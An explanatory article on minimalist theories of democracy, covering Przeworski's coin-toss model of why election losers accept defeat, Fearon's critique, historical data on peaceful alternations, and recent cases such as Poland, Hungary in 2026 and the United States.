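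Majorities might still have power over policy without sharing a single will. In *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016), Ingham offers a model in which majorities control incumbents who do nothing but divide up resources, the kind of policy most exposed to cycles. His book *Rule by Multiple Majorities* argues that many overlapping majorities can have control at the same time. The three regions give a rough idea of how this could be. Any two of them could vote out a government that refused something they both insisted on, so the government has reason to give way to any pair that unites. North and South have this power, and so do South and East, and North and East. They cannot all get their way at once, but each pair has the power even when it isn't using it. (Ingham argues separately, against Schumpeter, that citizens without definite opinions might have control as well.)

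### Does Riker's argument defeat his own position?

Riker wanted elections to let voters remove bad officials. But if results are arbitrary, removals are too, and an official who may lose no matter what he does has no reason to behave well. In his book chapter *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, Mackie argues that Riker's liberalism amounts to the random removal of officials and so fails along with populism. Riker partly admitted this when he called elections an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

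Dowding has the best answer. Riker used "arbitrary" to mean that the result depends on the voting rule as well as on voters' preferences, and so need not reflect those preferences faithfully, not that it is random. Elections can discipline politicians as long as bad ones are more likely to lose than good ones. Voters may sometimes throw out an honest mayor or punish a president for a drought, but a mayor who wants to stay in office will still do better to avoid taking bribes.

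The answer works best with only two candidates, because there can be no cycle and voters gain nothing by voting strategically. With more candidates, the voting rule can keep an unpopular incumbent in office. If A were the incumbent in the first example, plurality would return A to office even though 60 voters rank A last, while a runoff would not. The choice of voting rule therefore matters even to someone who wants elections only for removing rulers.

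Dowding's answer also requires more than Riker's definition does. Ingham imagines a rule under which an incumbent leaves office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice then all come up six. Voters could remove their rulers under this rule, so it passes Riker's test as he stated it, but no politician would worry about being removed. A minimalist can exclude this rule by requiring that any majority be certain of being able to remove an incumbent. Ingham then imagines a country where anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do, and they all hold the same unpopular opinions. Its voters can replace their rulers as often as they like without changing any policy. To explain what is wrong there, a critic has to mention what the voters want, which Riker hoped to avoid.

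Riker distrusted referendums and citizens' juries and preferred elected representatives, but Ingham concludes that he had this backwards. Citizens who vote on laws themselves control those laws directly, even if their majorities form cycles, just as a taxi driver who keeps changing his mind still controls where the taxi goes. Citizens who elect representatives are like the passenger, who controls where the taxi goes only if the driver responds to what the passenger wants. Representative government therefore depends more than direct democracy does on some idea of what the people want. This doesn't show that referendums produce better laws, and Ingham doesn't claim that they do. Referendums also give control of the agenda to whoever writes the question.

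Riker can keep his liberalism if he gives up the claim that all voting is meaningless. When 80 percent of voters reject a corrupt mayor in a two-candidate race, they show that they prefer the challenger. Observers, and probably the next mayor, can understand that without a complete collective ranking of every possible policy.

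## Why would losers obey an election result?

Przeworski argues that even if chance alone picked the rulers, people who want power might wait their turn instead of fighting for it. This defense of elections does not depend on their controlling officials, so it survives Mackie's objection that elections would be useless for that purpose if they removed officials at random, as Riker sometimes suggested.

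He took his standard from Popper, who published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) quotes Popper's criterion that in a democracy the government "can be dismissed by the ruled without bloodshed". Popper did not think majority rule was enough, because a majority of people under six feet tall might make the taller minority pay all the taxes. He called rulers tyrants if they failed to protect the institutions through which a minority can work for peaceful change. In Der Spiegel (1987), he divided all states into those whose people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot, and added that it was not worth arguing over what to call them. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he wondered whether readers had understood his theory, which does not describe democracy as the rule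 of the people.

Popper's criterion does not explain why a dismissed government would leave office. A president who refuses to leave commands the police who would have to remove him. Przeworski set out to show that elections can be self-enforcing, meaning that each side obeys the rules because obeying serves it better than breaking them. He assumed only that people want to avoid bloodshed, without claiming that violence is never justified.

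### A coin toss instead of an election

Przeworski imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin, which need not be fair. The incumbents stay if it lands heads and leave if it lands tails. The winners move into the palace and may take for themselves and their supporters everything the constitution allows, while the losers stay out and live on whatever is left. When the winners' term ends, they must toss the same coin again.

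Przeworski deliberately removed any electoral incentive to govern well, to see whether elections would still be worth having without it.

Adam Przeworski thought losers would obey even if a coin toss decided who governed, because both sides can expect to take turns in office. Neither side needs to respect the other or believe that the toss picked the better ruler. The losers might do better this year by rebelling, but they would give up their chance of winning peacefully later. If that chance is good enough and office is valuable enough, they do better by waiting. The winners would like to stay in power and hold no more tosses, but that might provoke a violent revolt, and they may be better off leaving when they lose.

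### When waiting is worth more than fighting

In Przeworski's simple model, two sides share one unit of benefits each term. The winner takes a share x, which is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − x. The incumbent wins the next election with probability e. The arrangement lasts if both sides expect more from continuing it than from fighting.

In the 1999 essay he left the value of the future unspecified. Przeworski (1997), in *Una defensa de la concepción minimalista de la democracia*, an earlier version of the essay, includes a rate at which the sides discount the future but gives no formula either. The formula and numbers that follow are an illustration and are not his. Suppose that each side values a benefit one term away at d times the same benefit now, where d is less than 1. Let W be the total value of being today's winner and L the total value of being today's loser:

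W = x + d[eW + (1 − e)L]

L = (1 − x) + d[eL + (1 − e)W]

In the second equation, the loser gets 1 − x now. Next term it loses again with probability e and wins with probability 1 − e. Adding the equations gives W + L = 1/(1 − d), the value of everything the two sides will ever share. Subtracting them gives W − L = (2x − 1)/(1 − d(2e − 1)), the advantage of having won today. The loser's value is therefore:

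L = ½ [1/(1 − d) − (2x − 1)/(1 − d(2e − 1))]

Suppose d is 0.9, so there is 10 to share in all, and a revolt is worth 4 to either side. A revolt would be worth that much if each side had an even chance of seizing everything and the fighting destroyed a fifth of it.

| Winner's share (x) | Incumbent's chance of winning again (e) | Value to winner | Value to loser | Loser's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
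| 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 4.3 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 3.6 | Revolt |

A loser that gets only a tenth of the benefits this term still obeys the result if it has an even chance of winning next time. It also obeys if the incumbent is very likely to win again but leaves it three tenths of the benefits. It revolts when the incumbent leaves it little and is also very likely to win again.

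In the first three rows, a winner who refuses to hold the next toss also does worse, because a fight is worth only 4. An incumbent who loses the toss has the same reasons as any other loser to accept the result. In the last row, a defeated incumbent would rather fight than leave.

An incumbent that can manipulate both its chance of winning again and its share of the benefits therefore has to limit at least one of them. With a 90 percent chance of winning again, it can take at most 78 percent of the benefits without provoking a revolt. With an even chance, it could take everything for a term and the loser would still wait for the next election. Przeworski argued more generally that even rulers who can rewrite the rules as they like may hold back if a revolt would harm both sides enough.

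Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015), in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, reached a similar result with a model in which parties can use force instead of competing for votes. The more an election can change policy, the lower the incumbents' chances of winning must be for both sides to respect the result. Constitutional and other limits on what winners may do allow elections to survive under a wider range of military balances, but only in divided societies.

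Przeworski and his coauthors also found that elections are competitive when the outcome makes some difference but not too much. Przeworski explains the lower limit in *How Democracy Works*, a later book chapter. If policies stay the same whoever wins, people may conclude that elections have no consequences and stop taking part. In the coin-toss model, if both sides always got half, each would have 5 and no reason to revolt, but the model leaves out whether anyone would bother to vote.

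Losers must also be patient enough to wait. Suppose d is 0.5, perhaps because the losers fear they will not survive until the next toss. The total to share is then only 2, and a revolt that yields the same proportion of it as before is worth 0.8. With a fair coin and a winner who takes nine tenths, waiting is worth only 0.6 to the loser, so it revolts, although a more patient loser would have waited.

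Real cases are harder to interpret than the table. When Orbán conceded in April 2026, his opponents had just won enough seats to amend the constitution, so he had less assurance about the next election than most losers do. He may have conceded because he expected a fair chance to return, or because he had no good way to fight the result.

Peace in the model need not be fair. Suppose a revolt is worth only 2 because the government has become better at crushing revolts. A loser would then put up with a winner who takes everything and has a 90 percent chance of winning again, since waiting is worth 3.2. It would even put up with a permanent ruler who left it three tenths, which is worth 3. The weaker the losers are, the more they will tolerate, so a lack of violence does not by itself show that an arrangement is democratic. Popper's criterion excludes a permanent ruler because it requires that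 people be able to dismiss the government.

### Why not sign a permanent settlement?

Two sides that can work out what they would get from a fight could agree to divide the benefits without fighting. In the example, each could take half every term, which is worth 5 for certain. Taking turns by tossing a fair coin is also worth 5 on average before the first toss, but it is riskier, so cautious people would prefer the fixed division.

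Przeworski argues that no contract can cover everything a government will have to decide. A settlement might divide existing tax revenue and public jobs but not mention an oil field that geologists discover ten years later. If the same ruler always decides whatever the contract leaves open, the ruler can use each decision to become stronger and make the other side weaker. The weaker side couldn't rely on a promise not to do so, because it could no longer punish a ruler who broke it. Przeworski concludes that the two sides put what they can into a constitution and let control over everything else change hands.

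This gives the parties a reason to take turns, but they could do that without elections. The political scientist James Fearon, who had worked on the model with Przeworski, came to think it made elections puzzling. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) points out that a coin or a fixed schedule of alternation would share power better than elections do. The parties could weight a coin to match each side's military strength, which they cannot do with voters. If elections are only a way to randomize, Fearon wrote, they are "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual". A schedule would also keep one side from controlling unforeseen matters forever, so any advantage of elections has to come from the voting.

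### Votes as a display of strength

Przeworski thinks that voting helps to keep the peace because it constitutes "flexing muscles", or a show of strength. He is not persuaded by the familiar view that people who take part in a vote have a duty to accept the result, and he knows of no evidence that taking part makes people comply.

If everyone were equally strong and equally armed, a party that won 60 percent of the vote would probably win a war too. The count would show the losers that they should not rebel, and the winners that 40 percent of the country could resist them if they canceled the next election or took too much. A coin toss would not give either side this information. Without competitive elections, dictators need secret police to find out who would resist them. Przeworski adds in *How Democracy Works* that even an election the incumbents are overwhelmingly likely to win reveals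 something about the resistance they might face.

He found the same idea in two older writers. Condorcet, who described the voting paradox, thought that societies adopted majority rule to keep the peace by giving authority to those who already had the force, rather than to avoid mistakes. In 1921 the British politician and scholar James Bryce applied the word "democracy" only to places where qualified citizens made up roughly three quarters of the inhabitants, so that their physical force broadly matched their voting power.

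Bryce's condition gives minimalists a reason to want a broad electorate, which Schumpeter's definition did not require. If most adults cannot vote, the vote count shows little about who would win a fight. The excluded adults also have little reason to wait for the next election, because they cannot vote in it.

Even when everyone can vote, an election only roughly measures how strong each side would be in a fight. Voting usually takes an hour or so, while rebels risk their lives, so a minority that cares intensely might outfight a majority that does not. Przeworski's claim that votes reveal who would rebel, and over what, depends on both sides being about equally willing to fight.

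### When force no longer follows numbers

Przeworski admits that votes stop predicting the outcome of a war once fighting becomes "professionalized and technical". A few thousand trained soldiers with aircraft can defeat a much larger crowd. This applies to nearly every modern state. AI that let a few people command large forces would further weaken the link between votes and military strength.

Suppose a professional army supports one side in the earlier example, so that a fight is worth 7 to that side and 1 to the other. With a fair coin and a winner's share of 0.7, the army's side would get 5.2 after winning a toss and 4.8 after losing one, so it would do better by fighting in either case. The danger now comes mainly from that side, which has little reason to give up office or wait for it. The other side would accept almost anything.

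Fearon gives a formula for a case in which the election winner controls everything for a term and the winner of a fight controls everything permanently. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits. If the rich and the poor are equally likely to win a fight, both prefer elections as long as each side has between a 40 and a 60 percent chance of winning them. If the rich control the army and would win four fights out of five, both sides prefer elections only if the rich have between a 64 and an 84 percent chance of winning them. A party of the rich that expected to win only three elections out of ten would therefore prefer a coup.

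The number of people on each side still matters in conflicts that soldiers cannot easily settle. *How Democracy Works* points out that groups have different kinds of power outside elections. Unions can strike, while multinational corporations can lobby but cannot bring crowds into the streets. An army can clear a square but may be unable to run the railways. The chapter therefore states a broader condition, that a group's power within political institutions must not differ too much from what it could achieve outside them. Voting may meet this condition fairly well where a government depends on the cooperation of many people.

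But Przeworski also writes that in a democracy "people who have guns obey those without them", which he calls part of the miracle of democracy. The coin toss does not explain why military officers obey, because they are not one of the two sides. They may fear that other officers would resist a coup, or they may believe soldiers should stay out of politics. The second reason is close to the sense of duty that Przeworski set aside, and his model needs something like it wherever soldiers could easily take power.

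### Evenly matched sides

When a side's military strength depends on how many supporters it has, a close election suggests to each side that it might well win a war. Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011) argue in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?* that a party with a good chance of winning elections may therefore also have a good chance of winning a fight, so democracy may be in most danger where competition is closest.

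Mauritius and Guyana are former British colonies that became independent in 1968 and 1966. People of Indian descent were about 70 percent of the population in Mauritius and about 50 percent in Guyana. If people voted along ethnic lines, the largest group's opponents could hope to win a later election in Guyana but not in Mauritius, so Przeworski's argument seems to favor democracy in Guyana. But Guyana became a one-party state under Forbes Burnham, while Mauritius has had open political competition.

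The coin-toss model can produce this result if the value of a fight depends on the size of each group. Suppose that fighting still destroys a fifth of the total of 10, and that a group with 70 percent of the population wins 70 percent of fights. A fight is then worth 5.6 to the majority and 2.4 to the minority. If the majority wins every election but leaves the minority three tenths of the benefits, the minority gets 3 and has no reason to revolt. Between two evenly matched groups, a fight is worth 4 to each, so a side that could never win an election would reject the same share. The unequal groups stay at peace even though power never changes hands, because the minority is too weak to gain more by fighting. Przeworski granted in 1997 that nothing within constitutional limits stops a majority from exploiting a permanent minority.

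Chacón and colleagues give a further reason why small parties might prefer elections. A party that is unlikely to win can make generous promises because it will probably never have to keep them, so it gets more votes than it has natural supporters. In a fight, fewer people back it than naturally support it, because they fear punishment for joining the losing side. As a party's support grows, the appeal of fighting can grow faster than the appeal of elections. If fighting is costly enough, though, both parties prefer elections however support is divided between them.

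Mauritius and Guyana differ in many ways, as Chacón and colleagues acknowledge, so they also compared municipalities within Colombia. Liberals and Conservatives killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people there from the mid-1940s to the early 1960s, in the conflict known as La Violencia. Between 1946 and 1950, the fighting was more intense in municipalities where the two parties had similar support. This fits their theory, but parties can also use violence to frighten away their opponents' voters, which helps them most where the vote is close. The Colombian pattern is therefore evidence against the idea that close competition alone brings peace, but it does not show why the parties fought.

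Some of this evidence is consistent with Przeworski's argument, because he never claimed that a good chance of winning was enough. Losers also consider what they would lose by fighting, their chances of prevailing and the harm that the winners might do. But the evidence weakens the simpler claim that parties accept defeat because they expect to take turns. Where the larger side wins both elections and wars, the expected losses from fighting may do more to keep the peace than the prospect of taking turns.

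### What keeps each side together?

The coin-toss model treats each side as a single player. *How Democracy Works* acknowledges that this is an assumption, because an organization can follow a strategy only if it can start and stop its followers' actions. The chapter quotes the French communist leader Maurice Thorez, who said in 1936, "One has to know how to end a strike." Parties once had daily contact with their supporters, but many now appear only at election time, and union membership has fallen sharply since about 1980. A party leader who accepts defeat may therefore be unable to send angry supporters home.

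Followers can also change their minds about the bargain after they lose. Some theorists argue that a group that did not intend to obey a rule would never have agreed to it. Przeworski replies that nobody can predict results exactly. A group may enter an election because it expects to gain, then lose and find its new situation worse than fighting. Its opponents may also have misjudged how much it would tolerate.

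Novillo (2025), in *Instituciones democráticas y violencia política*, uses Argentina to argue that elections alone do not prevent political violence. Argentina has held competitive elections for the past 25 years, and governments with authoritarian tendencies have lost and left office. Yet in those years protesters attacked Congress (in 2017), and someone tried to assassinate Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, a former president. Novillo concludes that winners and losers must also restrain themselves, a condition he draws partly from Schumpeter's idea of democratic self-control.

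Przeworski's argument is about organized parties, and he accepts that every society has fanatics who ignore the consequences of their actions, so an assassination attempt does not refute it. In his model, incumbents also restrain themselves when they expect a revolt. Novillo instead treats restraint as a separate choice that elections do not guarantee. The Argentine cases suggest that parties can obey national election results while some of their supporters use violence, so Przeworski's model explains less about violence than about who holds office.

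Organizing resistance to a government that refuses to leave is harder still. Fearon asks why any individual would take part, since protesting is dangerous and one more protester will rarely make the difference. If each person expects the others to stay home, it is sensible for everyone to do so, and the ruler can take whatever he likes.

In one of Fearon's models, a ruler divides resources among many citizens, who each see only their own share. A large enough protest would remove the ruler, but small protests go unnoticed. Citizens the ruler has cheated cannot tell how many others he has cheated, so they cannot coordinate. The only peaceful outcome in this model is that the ruler keeps everything.

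Elections can solve the problem of coordinating against a ruler in two ways. Everyone knows when the next election is due, so if the ruler cancels it, everyone sees this at once and knows that others have seen it too. If he holds the election, the people he has cheated vote against him, and the total shows them how many others oppose him. If he then loses and stays in office, the public has a clear occasion to act together. Citizens join in because they expect that if they let one violation pass, nobody will defend them against the next.

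Elections can also prevent revolts that would otherwise be necessary. Citizens often cannot tell whether bad times come from a bad ruler or from bad luck. Without elections, they can keep rulers honest only by rebelling whenever times are bad, even if the ruler has done nothing wrong. If bad luck comes in one year out of five and each revolt does 2 units of harm, the country would suffer an average of 0.4 units of harm a year from revolts even if every ruler were honest. With elections, citizens can vote the ruler out in bad years, and he leaves because he knows that they would rebel if he stayed.

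Fearon's account gives a better reason for voting than the coin toss does, because it restores the connection between a ruler's conduct and removal from office. It also depends less on disciplined parties. But it requires a lot from the ruler's own supporters, who must be ready to rebel even when he has cheated only other people and they themselves have shared in the gains. They have a reason to rebel if they expect to need the same help later. In a country where each side fears the other's victory more than the loss of free elections, many supporters may prefer to keep their ruler.

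Fearon's and Przeworski's solutions both require that people can see who won. In Ecuador, three people could once claim with some justification to be president, and the supreme court refused to settle the dispute. Fearon thought the greater danger was a ruler who cheats gradually, perhaps by banning one opponent, buying one television station and adding a few votes in certain districts, without ever taking a step large enough to bring everyone into the streets. Election monitors can help by publicly declaring a vote fraudulent, as domestic and foreign groups did before the mass protests in Ukraine in the winter of 2004–2005. But when monitors contradict one another, citizens again have to guess whether enough other people believe the ruler cheated.

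## How often have elections changed governments peacefully?

Rulers have seldom given up power because they lost an election. Przeworski studied about 3,000 elections held worldwide since 1788 and dated the first peaceful transfer of power between parties to 1801, in the United States. As of 2008, China, Russia and 66 other countries had never had such a transfer. In lecture slides from 2024, Przeworski counted 555 changes of power by election and 320 by coup since the Second World War, so coups accounted for more than a third of the total.

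The coin-toss model explains why parties that expect to take turns in government might obey an election result, but not how they come to expect this in a country where no government has ever lost an election.

### The first defeat

Rulers who have never lost an election cannot know what will happen to them if they do. Przeworski once told a reformer in the Polish communist party that the party would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that what mattered was "what we would lose". A defeated party might return to office, or its leaders might go to prison or into exile. Once a government has lost, stepped down and not been harmed, its opponents have more reason to step down when they lose. Przeworski therefore expected first alternations in power to be rare and later ones to come more easily.

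To test this, he divided each country's history into spells, which are periods of regular elections of any kind without a coup, a civil war or another major breach of the constitution. If elections resume after a breakdown, a new spell starts with no alternations. On average, the first alternation took nine elections, the second 3.4 and the third 2.3. Where power had not alternated before, incumbents rarely lost, and those who did often refused to leave. Later alternations came sooner mainly because incumbents were more willing to face real competition.

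Because Przeworski included elections of any kind, some spells belong to countries where nobody had a real chance of beating the government. A long wait for the first alternation can therefore reflect a lack of competition rather than losers repeatedly defying the voters.

Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, reports how many spells ended in a breakdown between 1820 and 2008:

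| Alternations so far | Spells that got this far | Spells that then broke down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 |
| 1 | 156 | 26 |
| 2 | 102 | 13 |
| 3 | 72 | 5 |
| 4 | 42 | 4 |
| 5 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| More than 6 | 18 | 0 |

About half of all spells broke down before the first alternation, and about one in six broke down after one. The others either went on to another alternation or were still unbroken when the data ended. No spell broke down after more than six alternations.

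Only 18 spells got that far, a small number on which to base a claim of immunity. If each had faced a further 4 percent risk of breakdown just once, the chance of seeing no breakdowns would have been almost 50 percent. But some of these countries went through many more alternations, each with its own risk of breakdown. In the United States, the party in power has lost a presidential election and peacefully left office 22 times since 1800.

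The result also depends on what counts as a breakdown. Przeworski included Norway in 1940, although Germany had invaded it. He left out France in the same year, when the Vichy regime replaced a republic that had seen nine alternations. Because of such cases, he says elections become safe somewhere between five and nine alternations.

### Income, dominant parties and presidents

Rich democracies hardly ever collapse. In his 1999 essay, Przeworski reported that a democracy with an income per person below 1,000 dollars a year had an expected life of about eight years, so roughly one in eight failed each year. Between 1,001 and 2,000 dollars, the expected life was 18 years. (These are 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.) No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, when its income per person was 6,055 dollars and the army took power.

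The Argentine threshold has held up well since the 1990s. In 2021 Przeworski counted 40 democracies with incomes above it, which had lasted about 1,300 years in total. Only Thailand's had collapsed, in 2014, at an income just above the threshold. Venezuela may be a second exception, but scholars disagree about when, or whether, its democracy ended. India is the opposite kind of exception, because its democracy survived while the country was poor.

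Przeworski's explanation is that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Losing an election may cost a party's supporters the same amount in taxes or benefits in a rich country as in a poor one, but supporters in the rich country can bear the loss more easily. They also have more to lose in a civil war.

Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more than once every five years but less than once every two. Both results fit the idea that losing parties accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. But a party might win a huge majority because its opponents are already too weak or too frightened to compete, in which case the majority would be a result of democracy's weakness rather than its cause.

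The most disputed finding is that democracies with a directly elected president who does not depend on parliament had an expected life of 21 years, compared with 72 years for parliamentary ones. Przeworski thought this was because voters so rarely remove presidents. Two out of three presidents who ran again won, and most of the others left because of term limits.

José Antonio Cheibub later argued that presidential democracies break down more often because of their military past, not because they are presidential. They more often follow military dictatorships, and an army that has ruled before is more likely to seize power again. If he is right, a country with such an army would gain little by switching to a parliamentary system. By 2021 Przeworski listed only income and past political history as firmly established influences on whether democracies survive. He listed income inequality as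 a possible third, but the data on it are poor.

### Do elections bring peace, or does peace preserve elections?

The risk in the table could fall even if no country learned anything, because fragile countries drop out and leave the sturdier ones. Suppose 400 countries start holding elections. Half are fragile and always have an even chance of breaking down before the next alternation, while the other half never break down. Before the first alternation, 100 of the 400 fail, or 25 percent. Of the 300 that remain, 100 are fragile and 50 of those fail, or 17 percent of the 300. Then 25 of the remaining 250 fail, or 10 percent.

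Przeworski checked whether income and electoral history could account for the pattern, and past alternations still went with a lower risk of breakdown. This answers the objection that the survivors were simply richer, but it doesn't rule out unmeasured differences, such as whether a country's officers think soldiers should stay out of politics.

His definition of a spell also limits what the data can show about peace. Because a civil war ends a spell, no spell can contain one. The figures show how long countries have kept holding elections without such a breakdown, but they can't show how much violence those countries would have suffered without elections.

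Wealth probably does more to preserve elections than to create them. Przeworski told Gultasli that he had found no evidence that dictatorships are more likely to become democracies as they grow richer. Rich democracies are common partly because democracies that reach a high income tend to survive. Rich countries would probably have been fairly peaceful under other systems too, so comparing rich democracies with poor dictatorships exaggerates how much elections contribute to peace.

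Dawn Brancati and Jack Snyder studied civil wars that ended after the Second World War and found that holding elections soon after a civil war generally raised the risk of renewed fighting. The risk was lower where one side had won decisively, fighters had disarmed, peacekeepers were present or the parties shared power. This is consistent with Przeworski's argument, because just after a war both sides still have their weapons and neither has ever seen the other accept defeat. The loser of an election therefore has a reason to fight and little reason to trust the winner. But this also means that elections alone cannot create peace where the conditions for accepting defeat are missing.

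Very close elections provide better evidence about cause. *Electoral Turnovers*, a study covering many countries, compares elections that incumbents narrowly lost with those they narrowly won. A few votes either way are largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. Countries where power changed hands did better on several measures of economic performance, human development and the quality of democracy. This supports Przeworski's view that alternation itself does some good, although very close elections usually happen in countries where the opposition already has a real chance of winning.

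### Elected governments that weaken competition

Przeworski's table records breakdowns that have a specific date, such as 11 September 1973 in Chile, when the army overthrew Salvador Allende. Coups against democracies have since become rare. Przeworski counts them only in Thailand this century, because he does not consider the African governments that soldiers have recently overthrown to be democratic. Democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens the competition that could remove it, is now the more common danger.

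Law and Justice governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. Przeworski told Kempf (2025), in *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic*, that the party tried to take apart the independent judiciary and public control of the media. It also tried to have its friends buy media companies, which it then supported with government money. Each of these steps can make the next election harder for the opposition to win without cancelling it.

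The opposition has to decide when to resist. If it holds mass protests soon after losing, it can seem to be rejecting the voters' choice. If it waits until the danger is obvious, the government may have become too strong to stop, as Przeworski thinks happened in Venezuela and Turkey.

Voters could solve this problem by punishing any candidate who attacks the rules, but many are unwilling to do so. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also took undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percent of the vote on average. In contests that resembled real ones, where the candidates' parties and policies differed in the usual ways, they lost only about 3.5 percent. That is enough to decide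 a close race, but a candidate in a safe seat could ignore it.

These voters may still value democracy. Przeworski pointed out that someone who thinks abortion is murder may vote for an opponent of abortion who breaks campaign finance laws. He recalled that only about 6 percent of Americans would reject every violation of democratic rules, whatever they were offered in return. But Carles Boix and his colleagues found that people strongly reject giving up democracy altogether. A government can therefore get away with small violations but lose badly if it goes too far, and neither it nor its opponents can be sure where that point is.

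### Poland, Hungary and the next election

In November 2025, Przeworski told Kempf that Poland's Law and Justice was the first backsliding government to lose an election, apart from one in Sri Lanka long before. This was an exaggeration, since Jair Bolsonaro had lost in Brazil in 2022, and Przeworski himself cited Brazil in 2026 as evidence that voters can reverse backsliding. Reversing it takes longer than winning an election, and Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find in *Democracy Report 2026* that Poland has improved under its new government but is still less democratic than it was in 2015.

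Hungary is a harder test because Orbán had sixteen years to build up his advantages. Fidesz still fell from 54 percent of the vote and 135 seats in 2022 to 36.7 percent and 52 seats in 2026, according to D-Hub. Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026) reports that the party reelected Orbán as its leader two months after the election and that he promised never to give up. Fidesz had lost office but kept competing, as Przeworski's argument requires of losers.

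It is still uncertain whether the winners will keep that contest fair. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes how Magyar spent his first hundred days dismantling Orbán's system using that system's own tools. He forced Orbán's allies out of office, including the country's president, and ordered a pause at the public broadcasters. In late October, Petrov (2026), in *Hungary Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*, reported that the government was still occupied with an anti-corruption drive and a deal to release European Union funds.

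There are good reasons to remove the officials whom Orbán appointed to protect his party, since a government that left them in place might be unable to restore fair competition. But Magyar could fill the same posts with his own supporters. Tisza holds 71 percent of the seats, and Fidesz previously held 68 percent. Both majorities seem dangerously large, judging by Przeworski's older data. D-Hub, which welcomed Orbán's defeat, asks how much freedom democrats should give Tisza and whether it will reform the electoral rules that now favor it. The government has promised a new constitution, which it would draft over twelve to eighteen months and put to a referendum. In *Hungary After Orbán*, De Kergolay proposes judging the government's success by whether it builds a system that no leader can capture again. In applying that test, a minimalist would care most about whether Fidesz could win the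 next election and take office.

### Is democracy declining around the world?

Przeworski told Gultasli in 2026 that there is no worldwide crisis of democracy. He agreed that parties have weakened and new ones have risen on the right, but argued that people should not confuse a government they dislike with the end of free elections. His examples included Italy, where a party with fascist roots leads the government and, in his view, still respects democracy.

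Nord and colleagues work with V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. Their report, by contrast, lists Italy among ten countries newly moving toward autocracy and counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The autocracies were home to 74 percent of the world's people.

Przeworski called V-Dem "a figment of the imagination" and said there are more democratic countries today than ever before. V-Dem's count doesn't support that claim, since it rose from 36 democracies in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016 and has since fallen. But many countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, and Nord and colleagues estimate that the true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The fall since 2016 is therefore less certain than V-Dem's count suggests.

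The size of the decline also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. V-Dem scores each country from 0 to 1 for liberal democracy, which includes courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. The average country's score has dropped 10 percent since 2012, to about its level in 1995. Weighted by population, the average has dropped 30 percent since 2003, to its level in 1978. India accounts for much of the difference. Someone who wants to know how many people can remove their rulers has good reason to give India more weight than Timor-Leste, but someone studying how often democracies fail should count each country once.

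A more basic dispute is whether experts' ratings of democracy are reliable. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, instead used indicators that require less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggest that gloomy news may have made experts rate countries more harshly. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* calls their approach "quasi-minimalist" because it gives so much weight to whether elections replace governments, although they also looked at limits on executives and at the media.

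However, incumbents can keep losing at the same rate even as elections become less fair. Suppose they used to lose 50 of every 100 elections, then became so unpopular that they would lose 60, but still lose only 50 because they control the news. Little and Meng accept that leaders may now use methods too subtle for the study's indicators to detect, but they argue that existing evidence does not justify claiming a major decline on that basis.

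The charge of bias is also unproven. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, which surveyed experts on American democracy, found that those who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. This makes it less likely that V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic people, but all the experts could still share the same pessimism. In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng wrote that they had wanted to start a debate rather than settle how democracy had changed.

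Hungary and Botswana show why neither approach is enough. V-Dem classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a regime whose elections are not free and fair enough, only months before Orbán lost an election and left office. The classification may still have been right, since a government can lose an unfair election. V-Dem counted Botswana as a democracy for more than fifty years, although the same party won every election until 2024, when it lost and left office peacefully. Before then, an observer relying on alternation alone could not have known whether the party kept winning because voters preferred it or because it would never have accepted defeat.

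The two sides agree about the United States, where Przeworski thinks democracy is "truly in danger". V-Dem's score for the country fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Congress's ability to check the president declined the most. The ratings for the conduct of elections stayed the same, but V-Dem updates them only in election years, and it judged the 2024 elections free and fair.

Przeworski's model, based on income and past alternations in power, put the odds of a constitutional breakdown in the United States in 2020 at about one in a billion. The constitution survived, but the losing president refused to concede and a crowd invaded Congress. Przeworski found no earlier case like it in a rich democracy with a long history of alternation.

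He suspects that the model leaves out political hostility, which can make any defeat feel unbearable. In 1960, about one in twenty supporters of either American party would have been unhappy if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010, a third of Democrats and almost half of Republicans would have been. He considers this explanation plausible but unproven. If it is correct, decades of peaceful alternation protect a country less than the table suggests, because the past cases come from countries where losing mattered less to people.

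The Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, so the president's party can still lose a national vote. But midterm elections do not replace the president, and Donald Trump refused to accept his defeat in the 2020 presidential election.

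## Can the people control policy without a collective will?

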